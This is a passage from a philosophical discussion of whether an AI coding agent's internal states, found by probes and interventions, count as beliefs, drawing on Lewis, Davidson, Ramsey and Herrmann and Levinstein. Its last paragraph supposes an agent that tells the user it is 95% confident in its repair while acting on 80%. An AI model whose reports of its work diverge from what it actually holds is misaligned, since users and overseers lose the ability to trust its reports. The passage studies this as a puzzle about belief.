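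More interventions could distinguish a higher credence that the program works from a weaker desire for working programs. If the state is a credence, raising it should also make the agent more willing to tell the user that the program is ready, and less willing to keep looking for faults. If the researchers then reward the agent for finding faults instead of for submitting working programs, the same change should make it search less, because it expects to find nothing. A weaker desire would not have all these effects.

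If one state did have them, and also responded to evidence, it would be very hard to deny that it plays the role of the agent's belief. On Lewis's definition it would *be* the belief, without further experiment. The behaviourist could still say that it only causes a pattern of choices. Further interventions could not settle this disagreement, because both sides would predict the same results. But the experiments would have shown that the agent differs from the computer with a table of Nora's choices, in which no single change could have produced such a pattern.

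Davidson could also accept that this agent's belief is a state of its network. He would not expect another agent to have the same kind of state, and in practice researchers fit a new probe to each network. They would also need the agent's behaviour to interpret what they found, since only its choices about tests showed that the change was a rise from 0.8 to 0.95.

The experiments might instead find two states, one that determines what the agent says about its repair and another that determines how much it will pay for a test. That would explain why it states 95% confidence but acts on 80%. Ramsey's definition would identify its credence with the second state, or at least with the choices the second state produces. Herrmann and Levinstein might conclude that neither state is coherent enough, or used widely enough, to count as what the agent believes.
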